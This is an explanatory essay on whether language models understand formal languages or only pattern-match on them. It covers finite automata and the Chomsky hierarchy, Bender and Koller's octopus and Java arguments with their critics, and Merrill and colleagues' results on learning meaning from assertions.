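# Do Language Models Understand Formal Languages or Pattern-Match on Them?

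## What are formal languages, and what can a model be asked to do with one?

A formal language consists of all the strings of symbols from a fixed set that satisfy exact rules. Examples include the set of correctly bracketed arithmetic expressions and the set of syntactically valid Python programs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They now write working programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check, both of which must follow formal rules exactly.

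Researchers disagree about how language models write valid code. Some think a model that does so reliably must have learned the rules in some form. Others think it has seen so much code that it can produce code that looks valid, but that it will fail when a case is unusual enough. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, ask whether the models are "merely sophisticated pattern matchers", and Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, start from almost the same question.

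The phrase "pattern matching" is a little misleading, because in computing it often means something exact. A search tool that finds every file name ending in ".wav" matches a pattern and makes no mistakes. In the dispute over language models, the phrase means judging a new string by how similar it is to strings already seen.

### Strings, languages and the simplest machine

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {a, b}. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, such as abba. The empty string, which has no symbols, also counts. A language is any set of strings over the alphabet. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, warn readers not to assume that the term carries anything else from the everyday meaning of "language". For example, a set of rules can accept "cat" and reject "katze" without containing any information about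 animals.

A short language can be written as a list of its strings. An infinite one needs a finite set of rules that generates it, called a grammar. Most languages have no grammar, because there are uncountably many languages but only countably many finite grammars, as the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956).

One formal language is the set of strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of b's. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can decide whether a string belongs to this set. It starts in "even", switches state when it reads a b, and stays in the same state when it reads an a. It accepts the string if it finishes in "even" and rejects it otherwise. On abba, it starts in "even", then goes to "even", "odd", "even" and "even", so it accepts. On ab, it finishes in "odd" and rejects.

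This is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. In the standard definition, given by Shelat and colleagues, a DFA has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a function that determines the next state from the current state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. A DFA recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and no others. The languages that DFAs can recognise are called regular languages, and they are exactly the ones that regular expressions can describe. For strings with an even number of b's, the expression is a\*(ba\*ba\*)\*, where the star means "repeat the preceding item zero or more times".

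A DFA keeps only the information it needs about its input. Erickson's lecture notes *Finite-State Machines* (2025) illustrate this with a procedure that tests whether a binary number is divisible by 5. In one example, the first ten digits represent 187, but the procedure stores only the remainder, 2. The next digit is 0, which doubles the number to 374, and the procedure updates the remainder to 4 without needing the number itself. Keeping a correct record like this while reading the input is called state tracking.

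### Why a window of recent symbols fails

The textbook n-gram model, as taught in Aalto University's *Markov chains and n-gram models*, predicts the next word from only the previous n − 1 words.

Such a rule can't determine whether a string has an even number of b's. If it sees only the last five symbols, it must give the same answer for baaaaa and bbaaaaa, since both end in five a's, even though the first has one b and the second has two. Widening the window to a thousand symbols doesn't help, because a thousand a's can follow the b's. On random strings, if even one symbol lies outside the window and is equally likely to be an a or a b, the rule can do no better than chance.

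A rule that slides its window along the whole string can still fail. Rogers and Pullum (2011), in *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy*, analyse rules that do this and reject a string if the window ever contains a forbidden block. Suppose the window is four symbols wide, with the beginning and end of the string each counting as a symbol. The strings baaab and aaa are both legal, so the rule must permit every block in them. But every block of baaa occurs in one of those two strings, so the rule also accepts baaa, which is illegal because it has one b.

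Rogers and Pullum then consider stronger rules that record which blocks have occurred, count them up to some limit, or note their order. None of these rules can recognize the strings with an even number of b's, because that requires a count that can restart any number of times. The two-state machine does this by switching states at each b. It stores one bit, far less than a thousand-symbol window holds, but that bit records whether the number of b's so far is even or odd. The language is therefore a simple example of the difference between matching patterns and tracking state.

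### When a fixed number of states is too few

The other standard example is the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Chomsky gave it a grammar with two rules, Z → ab and Z → aZb, where Z is a placeholder that never appears in a finished string. Applying the second rule twice turns Z into aZb and then aaZbb, and applying the first rule then gives aaabbb. A grammar is context-free if each of its rules rewrites a single placeholder, regardless of what is on either side of it. Such grammars can nest one structure inside another, so they suit brackets and programming languages.

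No DFA recognises aⁿbⁿ. There are 21 strings of zero to twenty a's, so a DFA with twenty states must reach the same state after two of them, say three a's and seventeen a's. It then processes whatever follows in the same way, so if it accepts aaabbb, it also accepts seventeen a's followed by three b's. The same argument applies to any finite number of states. *Proving Nonregularity*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois, gives the general test that a language is not regular if infinitely many beginnings of strings each need their own state.

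The proof depends on n having no upper limit. If n is capped at 50, a DFA exists, because any finite set of strings has one. This matters for language models, which are also finite. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a model with a finite context length is equivalent to a finite-state machine. That is true but settles little, since the equivalent machine needs a separate state for every possible filling of the context. Rogers and Pullum point out that an animal with finite memory may still use a strategy that has no built-in limit, and fail when strings get too long. So failure on long strings does not by itself show that a system lacks the rule.

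### Stacks, tapes and the Chomsky hierarchy

To recognise aⁿbⁿ, a machine needs memory that grows with the input. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a memory that allows only the most recently added item to be removed. The machine adds an item for each a and removes one for each b. It accepts if the stack empties exactly when the string ends and no a comes after a b.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape on which it can write, erase and move in either direction. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) gives a small example with three instructions. If the machine reads 0, it writes 1 and moves right. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves right. If it reads a blank, it switches to a second state, which has no instructions, so it halts. This flips every digit in the original string. Computer scientists broadly accept that a Turing machine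 can carry out any computation.

The Chomsky hierarchy arranges languages by the machine it takes to recognise them, and each class contains the ones above it in the table.

| Class | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | DFA | a fixed number of states | an even number of b's |
| Context-free | pushdown automaton | states and a stack | aⁿbⁿ |
| Context-sensitive | linear-bounded automaton | states and a tape in proportion to the input | a string followed by its own copy, such as abbabb |
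| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | states and an unlimited tape | programs that eventually halt |

The hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory they require, not by difficulty. Fitch and Friederici observe that the Manhattan phone book is regular because it is a finite list, yet no human could learn it.

### How a language model handles a string

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a neural network design that processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

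A transformer can use any token in its input, including a b at the start, so the argument against n-gram rules does not apply to it. Transformers have limits of their own, but theorists reach different conclusions about them under different assumptions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) sets out to reconcile these results.

A model can do more if it writes intermediate text before its answer and reads it back, because this chain of thought serves as memory. For abba, it could write "even, odd, even, even", since each word depends only on the word before it and the next symbol. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) reviews proofs that transformers with extra scratch space can compute anything a Turing machine can. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

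### What experimenters ask for

Researchers test "understanding a formal language" through at least seven different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

Dong and colleagues test models on both recognition and generation. For recognition, the model decides whether aaabbb belongs to aⁿbⁿ. For generation, it writes the string for n = 5. The raw scores are hard to compare because random guessing gets about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, and a model that may choose its own n can always answer correctly with ab.

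In parsing, the model has to give a string's derivation. For aabb, it has to show that Z becomes aZb and then aabb, not just say that the string is legal. A derivation can carry information that the string alone does not. Chomsky's English example is "they are flying planes", which has one derivation if "they" refers to pilots and another if it refers to specks on the horizon.

A model can also be asked to infer the language from examples. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) ranks this as harder than producing strings or recovering their structure, because the grammar is not given. Suppose a learner has seen only aaabbb. Rogers and Pullum list several languages it could come from: equal numbers of a's and b's in order, any number of a's followed by any number of b's, strings of even length, or a finite list. More examples narrow the choice but don't settle it. The review *Formal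 Grammars in Business Process Management* (2026) covers a theorem by E. Mark Gold about learners who see only legal strings. If the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one, no method is guaranteed to settle eventually on the right answer. A learner who guesses too large a language never sees an example that proves the guess wrong.

Experiments soften this by sampling strings from a grammar whose rules have probabilities. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns the distinct strings alternately to a training set and a test set, so no test string appears in training.

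In other experiments, researchers describe a language and ask the model to build an automaton for it. One problem from Shelat and colleagues is to build a DFA that accepts the strings whose third-to-last symbol is a. A program can check the answer exactly, and one wrong transition can make it incorrect.

When asked to run a machine, the model instead receives the automaton and an input and has to carry out the steps. A prompt in *TempoBench* (2025) describes an automaton with 8 states and 16 transitions, and the model must give the input read, the output produced and the resulting state at every step. In the Turing machine experiment, the model must execute a single transition, display the tape, and wait for a command to continue or stop.

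The last task is to state what a program computes. Given print(2+3), the model should output 5. The value an expression stands for is called its denotation. Finding it requires knowing what + does, which the prompt usually leaves out.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether models understand formal languages mix up three separate questions.

A model can be tested on new cases, which may be strings it has not seen, strings longer than any in training, or whole languages it has not seen. Staying accurate on longer strings is called length generalization, and it is a valuable test because a model cannot pass it by memorising a list of short strings. Success on a familiar language is poor evidence of generalization. Shelat and colleagues count "even number of a's" among the standard textbook patterns, so a model that correctly draws the two-state machine for it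 may just be remembering it.

A system can decide whether a string has an even number of b's in several ways. It could flip a state at each b, count all the b's and check whether the total is even, or recall the answer for strings it has seen. On short strings, all three give the same answers. A shortcut is a procedure that gives right answers on familiar inputs without carrying out the rule step by step. Rogers and Pullum argue that success at recognition cannot reveal the mechanism, because every class of languages has many equivalent descriptions. Success shows only what information the mechanism must be sensitive to. Dong and colleagues ask models for a trace of the steps as well as an answer, which helps, but the trace a model writes may differ from what happened inside it.

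Another question is whether the symbols mean anything to the model. A two-state electronic circuit correctly classifies every string by whether it has an even number of b's, and it uses the textbook procedure, but few people would say it understands anything. The a's and b's stand for nothing, so there is nothing to understand beyond which strings belong to the language. In a program, by contrast, 2+3 stands for 5, and a programmer wrote it for a reason. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system that learns only from form, the visible marks of a language, cannot learn what those marks mean.

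## Can a system trained only on text learn what the text means?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however sophisticated the system is and however much text it is trained on. They wrote the paper because other researchers had begun to say that large language models understand text, and the press had repeated the claim. The paper won the best theme paper award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and people debated it at length in the conference chat and on Twitter.

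### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller define form as any observable part of language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, and it concerns something outside language. For example, someone who says "it's cold in here" may want a window shut.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. The words "it's cold in here" can convey a wish for a closed window or a warning to bring a coat, so they belong to at least two pairs. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. The words alone rarely determine i, so a listener also draws on what they know about the speaker and the setting.

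Conventional meaning is what all uses of an expression have in common. The conventional meaning of "it's cold in here" is that the temperature around the speaker is low, whatever the speaker wants done about it. Even conventional meaning needs something outside the text, because "cold" has to connect to temperature, perhaps through the senses or through a formal model of the world like those logicians build.

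Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation that pairs expressions with communicative intents. They argue that because text contains only the expressions, a system trained on text alone cannot learn which intents go with them, however much text it studies.

### The octopus test

Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, living alone on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's likely replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Can O keep this up without A becoming suspicious?

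In routine exchanges, O can draw on B's old replies. But then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the instructions to any object. It can send vague praise, since B has praised things before, but it can't say whether the arm will snap. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks for advice. According to Bender and Koller, O, unlike B, could not picture the scene and come up with a suggestion.

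The octopus story has two well-known forerunners. In John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concludes that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't understanding, however good the answers are. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect the octopus's answers to go wrong eventually. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is closer to Bender and Koller's concern with learning. Harnad imagines a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the system never connects them to the things they refer to. He thought a machine could solve this problem by linking its symbols to sensory input.

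### What a test could show

The octopus test is not meant to be run as an experiment. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a long essay on the dispute, points out that Bender and Koller start from the system's lack of meaning and conclude that it would eventually fail, rather than inferring the lack of meaning from a failure. They say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", without specifying the test. Bender similarly wrote in the conference chat that the story is meant to show what is missing from O's input, and that whether O could really fool A matters less.

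This protects the claim from most evidence. If a model gives good advice about the bear, some harder test may still catch it out.

Bender and Koller also made a few specific predictions, which fared badly. In an appendix they gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, some prompts about the bear and some simple arithmetic. The advice was mostly incoherent and the sums were wrong or missing, and they suggested that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. The blogger Gwern Branwen then tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. It got the sums right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael isn't impressed by the advice, since GPT-3 could have recalled something like it from National Park Service pages. The arithmetic is harder to dismiss, because sums are expressions in a formal language and Bender and Koller had suggested that a pure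 language model couldn't work them out. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add that language models often give plausible answers about coconut catapults too. They therefore retell the story so that A never notices the swap, and ask only whether O's messages mean anything, which makes it much closer to Searle's room.

The paper closes with advice on how the field should judge its progress. Researchers who look only at their scores see steady progress but can't tell whether they are pursuing the right goal. Bender and Koller want them to ask "top-down" questions about where the work is meant to lead. They also recommend building new tasks with care, testing a model across several tasks, and analysing its successes as well as its errors.

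Michael gives an example of why this question is hard to settle. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense seems to settle it. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". She turned out to be right, as systems later scored over 90% and researchers found accidental clues in the sentences. But Michael notes that a sceptic who always answers this way can never be proved wrong.

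### All the Java on GitHub

Bender and Koller also apply their argument to the programming language Java, which suits it because a program's meaning hardly depends on who wrote it or when. They take that meaning, or denotation, to be the function from the program's inputs to its outputs, so each pair (e, i) now consists of a program and its denotation.

Suppose someone trains a language model of any design, for as long as they like, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, the website where programmers share their work. The model gets no compiler, no bytecode (the instructions that a compiler produces) and no sample inputs or outputs. Bender and Koller think that it plainly couldn't run a program if asked to. For example, the Java line `int x = 7 / 2` sets x to 3, because dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction. A reader who knew only which lines are legal couldn't tell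 whether the answer is 3 or 3.5, or whether the slash has anything to do with division.

Others pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether another piece gives the expected result, such as whether f(7) equals 3. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. But they say its developer would first have to equip it to find and interpret them, and the learner would then have partial grounding as well as form.

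Michael doubts that a model needs much beyond the code itself to learn what the code means. A model that predicts the next token will often meet a line that begins assertEquals(f(7), and the best prediction for what follows is usually the value of f(7), so learning to predict well includes learning to evaluate f. Ordinary code has other clues. For instance, programmers nearly always index an array with numbers within its bounds, which limits what the arithmetic behind those numbers could be. But he notes that programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices are biased, the model may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java.

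The Java argument seems right about a corpus with no tests and no other record of what programs do, but no working model has learned from such a corpus. Models' training data includes tests and tutorials that print a program next to its output.

### What the argument leaves alone

Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to many of the tasks that researchers set in formal languages. Whether abba has an even number of b's depends only on the string, so no intent is missing from the training data, and the argument gives no reason to expect a text-only model to fail. If a model does fail on long strings, the cause is something else, perhaps its architecture or how it learned. Classifying every string correctly wouldn't refute the argument either.

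Strings alone may not show how an expression should be parsed. One grammar for subtraction groups 10−4−3 as (10−4)−3 and another groups it as 10−(4−3). Both can generate exactly the same strings, so someone who sees only the strings can't tell which grammar the writers had in mind. The first grouping gives 3 and the second gives 9, so a single line reading 10−4−3 = 3 would show that the writers meant the first.

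Arithmetic shows the same gap between well-formed expressions and their values. If everyone agreed that + should mean multiply and × should mean add, fully bracketed expressions such as ((2+3)×4) would still be well formed. A list of true equations can therefore show which sign adds, but a list of well-formed expressions can't. So what a system can learn from a corpus depends heavily on whether the people who wrote it only followed the rules for well-formed expressions or also tried to say what is true. Mathematicians and programmers mostly do both, though they make mistakes.

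A program that checks formal proofs uses only their form, comparing each step with the permitted rules without relying on what the symbols mean. A model whose proofs pass the check has therefore shown that it can produce valid proofs, but someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning can still deny that the model understands the theorems.

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

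1. The meaning of an expression lies in its relation to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. Training on text alone gives a system form and nothing else.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between form and things outside language from the form alone.
4. So a system trained on text alone can't learn meaning, and since understanding means recovering the intent, it can't understand.

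The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and critics have attacked all three.

### Does meaning depend on intents?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that words get their meaning from objects. "Justice" has no object to point to and a perpetual motion machine can't exist, yet both expressions mean something. They also point out that a country could make its postage stamps of clear glass, or track them entirely online, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because what matters is that one pays for a stamp to have a letter delivered. On this view a concept's meaning is largely its place among other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it can't pick one out on the beach, but people who didn't know that water is H₂O also lacked part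 of a concept, and "water" still meant something to them.

Piantadosi and Hill write as if Bender and Koller equated meaning with reference, which isn't quite the definition in the 2020 paper. That paper defines meaning in terms of communicative intent, and an intent can concern abstract things like justice as well as physical objects. Piantadosi and Hill discuss intentions separately, and argue that a language model differs from a parrot in having rich internal states that cause what it writes. They say its sentences express whatever those states represent, and that large models probably do some implicit planning.

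The conceptual-role view looks strongest in logic. One of Piantadosi and Hill's examples is the symbol AND, which means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. There are four combinations, and it is hard to say what a system that always handled them correctly would still be missing. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes three problems with the view as a general theory. First, Ned Block, the philosopher who developed it, also required links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. Second, if each meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, a change to one part could change them all. Third, it is unclear whether statistics about the next token amount to real inferential roles or only simulate them. The first two problems hardly matter for a four-line truth table, but the third still does, and only a look inside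 the model could address it.

Other philosophers defend the role of intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. Whatever its merits for English, the argument doesn't carry over to what programs compute. A program typed at random would run exactly like the same program typed by an engineer. Bender and Koller define a Java program's meaning by its inputs and outputs, which leaves out the programmer's intent. Intent matters only when someone asks what a program is for, such as whether a function that sorts numbers is meant to rank runners or debtors.

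### Is a training text only form?

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) challenges the idea that a model's input consists of bare strings. If ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they have said nothing. But if Luke, who has read one short and mistaken article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts the same sentence, he has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's only real belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel better, but his word still refers to Peano because of its history, a chain of uses that leads back through other people to Peano himself.

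This is externalism, the view of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. If it is right, a language model might use "Peano" to refer to Peano in the same way Luke does, since it learned the word from people whose use of it traces back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. The conclusion depends on whether the model counts as a member of the linguistic community, and they leave open whether it can have even the minimal, implicit intention to use words as others do.

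Philosophers have since disagreed about that intention. As Millière and Buckner recount, Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did, and Gary Ostertag uses this requirement to object to the idea that language models can refer. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design meets this requirement, because developers build it to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass reference on. Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem, which is that models can introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have just drawn in text characters, and these names have no earlier use from which to inherit a reference.

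Almost every program defines its own variables, but the program and the rules of the language mostly determine what these new names stand for. A plus sign in a program means addition because the language's designers decided so, whether a person or a model typed it. A model's code therefore has a meaning, but this leaves open whether the model has learned that meaning. In a footnote, Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish their question, whether a model's words bear a relation to the world, from Bender and Koller's, whether the model can learn that relation.

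Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that only one of them matters here, a link between a representation and the thing it represents. In their view, adding images to the training data doesn't guarantee this link, because it may only tie one representation to another. They say reinforcement learning from human feedback can supply it. In this method, people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Plain next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. People who rank answers tend to prefer accurate ones, so training on their rankings can select internal states because those states track facts.

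Developers of chatbots routinely train them this way, so the systems that most people use no longer learn from form alone. For code, developers can go further and let a model learn from the results of running its programs. Still, Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly decline to say that grounded models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the reasonable question of what the grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding.

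### How much can a learner recover from form?

Statisticians often infer things they never observe directly, which gives reason to doubt the seemingly obvious premise that form can't reveal its relation to the world. Michael cites hidden Markov models, which assume that an unseen process moves between states and that each state affects the visible output. A learner that makes this assumption may recover the states from the output alone. It then needs only a short translation list to match its labels to the real ones.

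Suppose a DFA accepts exactly the strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of b's. If each b records a press of a light switch, each a records nothing, and the light starts off, then the accepted strings are the records that end with the light off. A learner that sees enough strings, marked as accepted or rejected, can work out that two states are enough and how each symbol changes the state, but not that the strings have anything to do with a light. If someone then tells it that the starting state means "off" and the other state means "on", it can immediately say whether the light is on after any record. Almost everything it knows came from the form of the strings, but it needed that remark to connect them to a light.

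Michael tells a similar story about colour. His octopus has learned from text alone how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool, and so on. It then comes ashore, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and a few other words mean. It can now use "lavender" correctly without having seen anyone apply the word to an object. Michael says it learned the word partly under water and partly on land.

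Piantadosi and Hill also cite evidence from experiments. Abdou and colleagues showed that a model trained on text recovers key parts of the geometry of colour space, and Patel and Pavlick found that large models given a few grounded examples could match their own structure to the real one. So text contains at least some of the relations between colours. These results make Bender and Koller's strict claim much narrower but don't refute it, because the grounded examples still had to come from outside the text.

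Bender accepted part of this in 2020. Language has a lot of structure, she wrote in the chat, so a system that gets a toehold somewhere could in principle combine it with the structure and go a long way. She added that she wasn't suggesting this was easy or that such systems existed. Koller still predicted failure, and said that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. When OpenAI reported that people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, Bender answered that human abilities go far beyond writing journalistic prose.

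Bender has kept to the argument since. In 2021 she and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, and her 2023 course slides at the University of Washington still present the 2020 paper.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The linguist Christopher Potts took up the question in an October 2020 blog post and later said in an interview (Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*) that models seemed to be "on the road to true understanding". He expected understanding to make their behaviour more systematic but no more trustworthy, since people also understand language and aren't always trustworthy.

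During the 2020 discussion, Jesse Dunietz asked how much of the grounding a learner could derive from a very small toehold and a vast amount of text. Nobody has a precise way to measure this for English. Code and logic have exact meanings, so researchers can prove what a learner could recover from a given kind of text, as William Merrill and colleagues have done.

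## When can the meaning of code or logic be worked out from text alone?

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might give a learner some of the meaning of Java. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied this idea mathematically, asking how much of a language's meaning a learner could work out if it could see the result of any test it chose. The answer depends largely on whether expressions keep the same value wherever they appear.

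### Assertions and emulation

An assertion states that two expressions have the same value in a given context. An expression's context is everything to its left and right. In 2+6+4, the expression 2+6 has nothing on its left and +4 on its right. The Python line `assert x == 3` is an assertion, and it is probably true because programmers write tests they expect to pass.

Merrill and colleagues give their learner an ideal source of assertions, called an oracle. The learner picks any two expressions and any context, and the oracle returns whether the two have the same denotation there. Real code provides less reliable and less complete information, since programmers test only some cases and get some of them wrong. So a learner that fails even with the oracle would also fail with the assertions in real code, but success with the oracle doesn't guarantee success on real code.

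Emulating a language means building representations of its expressions that preserve which ones have the same denotation. Formally, an emulator turns each expression into a representation. It can query the oracle any number of times but must eventually halt. A comparer then takes two representations and a context and, without access to the oracle, decides whether the two expressions have the same denotation in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if a single emulator and a single comparer give the correct answer for every language in the class, every context and every pair of expressions valid in that context.

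Emulation is a narrower goal than meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. A successful emulator would treat 2+3 and 4+1 as equivalent, but nothing would connect either expression to five coconuts.

### When every expression keeps its value

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, including when it stands alone. The value of a sum like 2+6 is the same wherever it appears as a unit, but the value of a variable x depends on an earlier line such as x = 2.

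Merrill and colleagues prove that the class of all strongly transparent languages is emulatable. The proof can be carried out by hand on a tiny language whose only numbers are 1 and 2 and whose only operation is +. The emulator lists every string over these three symbols, shortest first. The empty string is number 0, the strings 1, 2 and + are numbers 1 to 3, the nine strings of two symbols are numbers 4 to 12, and so on. To represent an expression, the emulator goes down the list and uses the oracle to compare each string with it until it finds one with the same value. It then outputs that string's number.

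For 1+1, the search stops at the string 2, so the output is 2. For 2+1, it stops at 1+2, which is number 20 on the list. For 1+1+1, it also stops at 20. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere on the list. The comparer only has to check whether two numbers match. Since an expression's value doesn't depend on context, two expressions that match on their own match everywhere.

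Every expression with the value three now has the label 20, and every expression with the value four has the label 29, the number of the string 2+2. The labels behave like values. We can add three and four by joining strings 20 and 29 with a plus sign and finding the label of the result, 1+2+2+2. In ordinary decimal notation the labels are even more useful, because the first string on the list with the same value as 2+3 is 5. A system that printed that string would be doing arithmetic using only the oracle's answers.

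The procedure is too slow to be practical, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with their length. Merrill and colleagues also extend the theorem to other relations between meanings, such as entailment, where one statement follows from another. For these relations, the emulator has to store a table of answers for each expression, and the table also grows exponentially.

### A constant that nobody can pin down

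The negative theorem uses programs like this one:

```python
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

Each program in the family has its own number in place of 7. In a companion version, the last line is `print(True)`. M is a constant built into the language and has the same value in every program. The learner doesn't know that value, which could be any whole number or infinite.

If M is infinite, leq() is true whatever number the program contains, so the oracle returns yes every time the emulator checks whether leq() equals True. The emulator has to stop at some point, say after trying 3, 10 and 500. If M were 501, it would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. But for the program containing 501, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 501. The comparer has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same verdict and gets one of them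 wrong. More queries don't help, because the same argument works with a larger finite M.

In a strongly transparent language, a single equality check is enough to tell whether two expressions are equal. Without strong transparency, leq() and True could agree in every context checked so far and differ in the next.

Only the general task is uncomputable. When M is unknown and the numbers are unlimited, no algorithm can ask finitely many questions and then be right about every program for every possible M. Anyone who knows M can easily run every program in the family, and a single question reveals what leq() equals in any one program. If the numbers go no higher than a million, the emulator can find M with about twenty questions by halving the range each time.

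The problem comes from combining context-dependence with an infinite set of candidate languages. Merrill and colleagues blame constructs such as variable binding, but these alone don't cause it. Under their definition, any single language whose values are computable is emulatable, since an emulator could have the interpreter built in. Their result therefore doesn't rule out an emulator designed for Python as it exists, variables included. They compare M to a cryptographic key, which an agent needs before it can understand the language.

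A learner could still do well in practice. It could try 0, 1, 2 and so on, assuming that M is infinite until leq() comes out false, when it would know M exactly. It would revise its assumption at most once and always end up with the right answer. If M is infinite, it could never be sure of that answer, but language models aren't required to be sure.

The April 2021 blog post *Ungrounded Meaning* objects to an earlier version of the proof, in which programs ran an arbitrary Turing machine for some number of steps. Emulating them required working out whether the machine would ever halt, which nobody can do in general, so humans would fail the test too. Merrill and colleagues later changed the definition, partly because the old one could make emulation impossible even for someone who knew the language perfectly. But a person with only the oracle's answers still couldn't determine M.

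Another of the post's points still holds after the revision. People can use a language to make general statements, such as that a program never halts, and a reader who understands "never" learns something that no list of individual tests could establish. One line in a manual would be enough for M. Real training text includes many manuals, but a learner has to understand them first.

### Training models on a small logic

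In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether real models could do what the positive theorem allows. They invented a language of logical formulas made from T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. For example, ((¬T) ∨ F) is false. They trained two models from scratch, each with about 87 million parameters. One was built like GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and the other like RoBERTa, which fills in hidden tokens.

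The training text consisted of 819.2 million lines of the form a=b, where a and b were different formulas with the same truth value. T and F never appeared alone on one side of the equals sign, so the models never saw a formula explicitly labeled as true.

Wu and colleagues then froze the models and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether two new formulas had the same value from the models' internal representations of them. They used a simple probe and a more flexible one that could weigh every token in the formula. They also tested directly whether the models preferred T or F to complete an equation such as ((¬T) ∨ F) = (T ∧ _).

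For comparison, they trained the same models on a version of the language in which a symbol's value depends on its context. The formulas look the same, but (¬T) also changes every T in the formula it is paired with to F. The formula ((¬T) ∨ T) is normally true, but in the altered language the second T means F, so the whole formula is false.

| Model and test | Transparent logic | Context-dependent logic |
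|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 copy, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 copy, flexible probe | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 copy, completing equations | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa copy, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa copy, flexible probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa copy, completing equations | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Probes on untrained copies of the models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the probes weren't solving the logic themselves. After training only on text, both models could evaluate formulas in the transparent logic that they had never seen. This is good evidence that the positive theorem has a practical counterpart, at least when the text is this clean.

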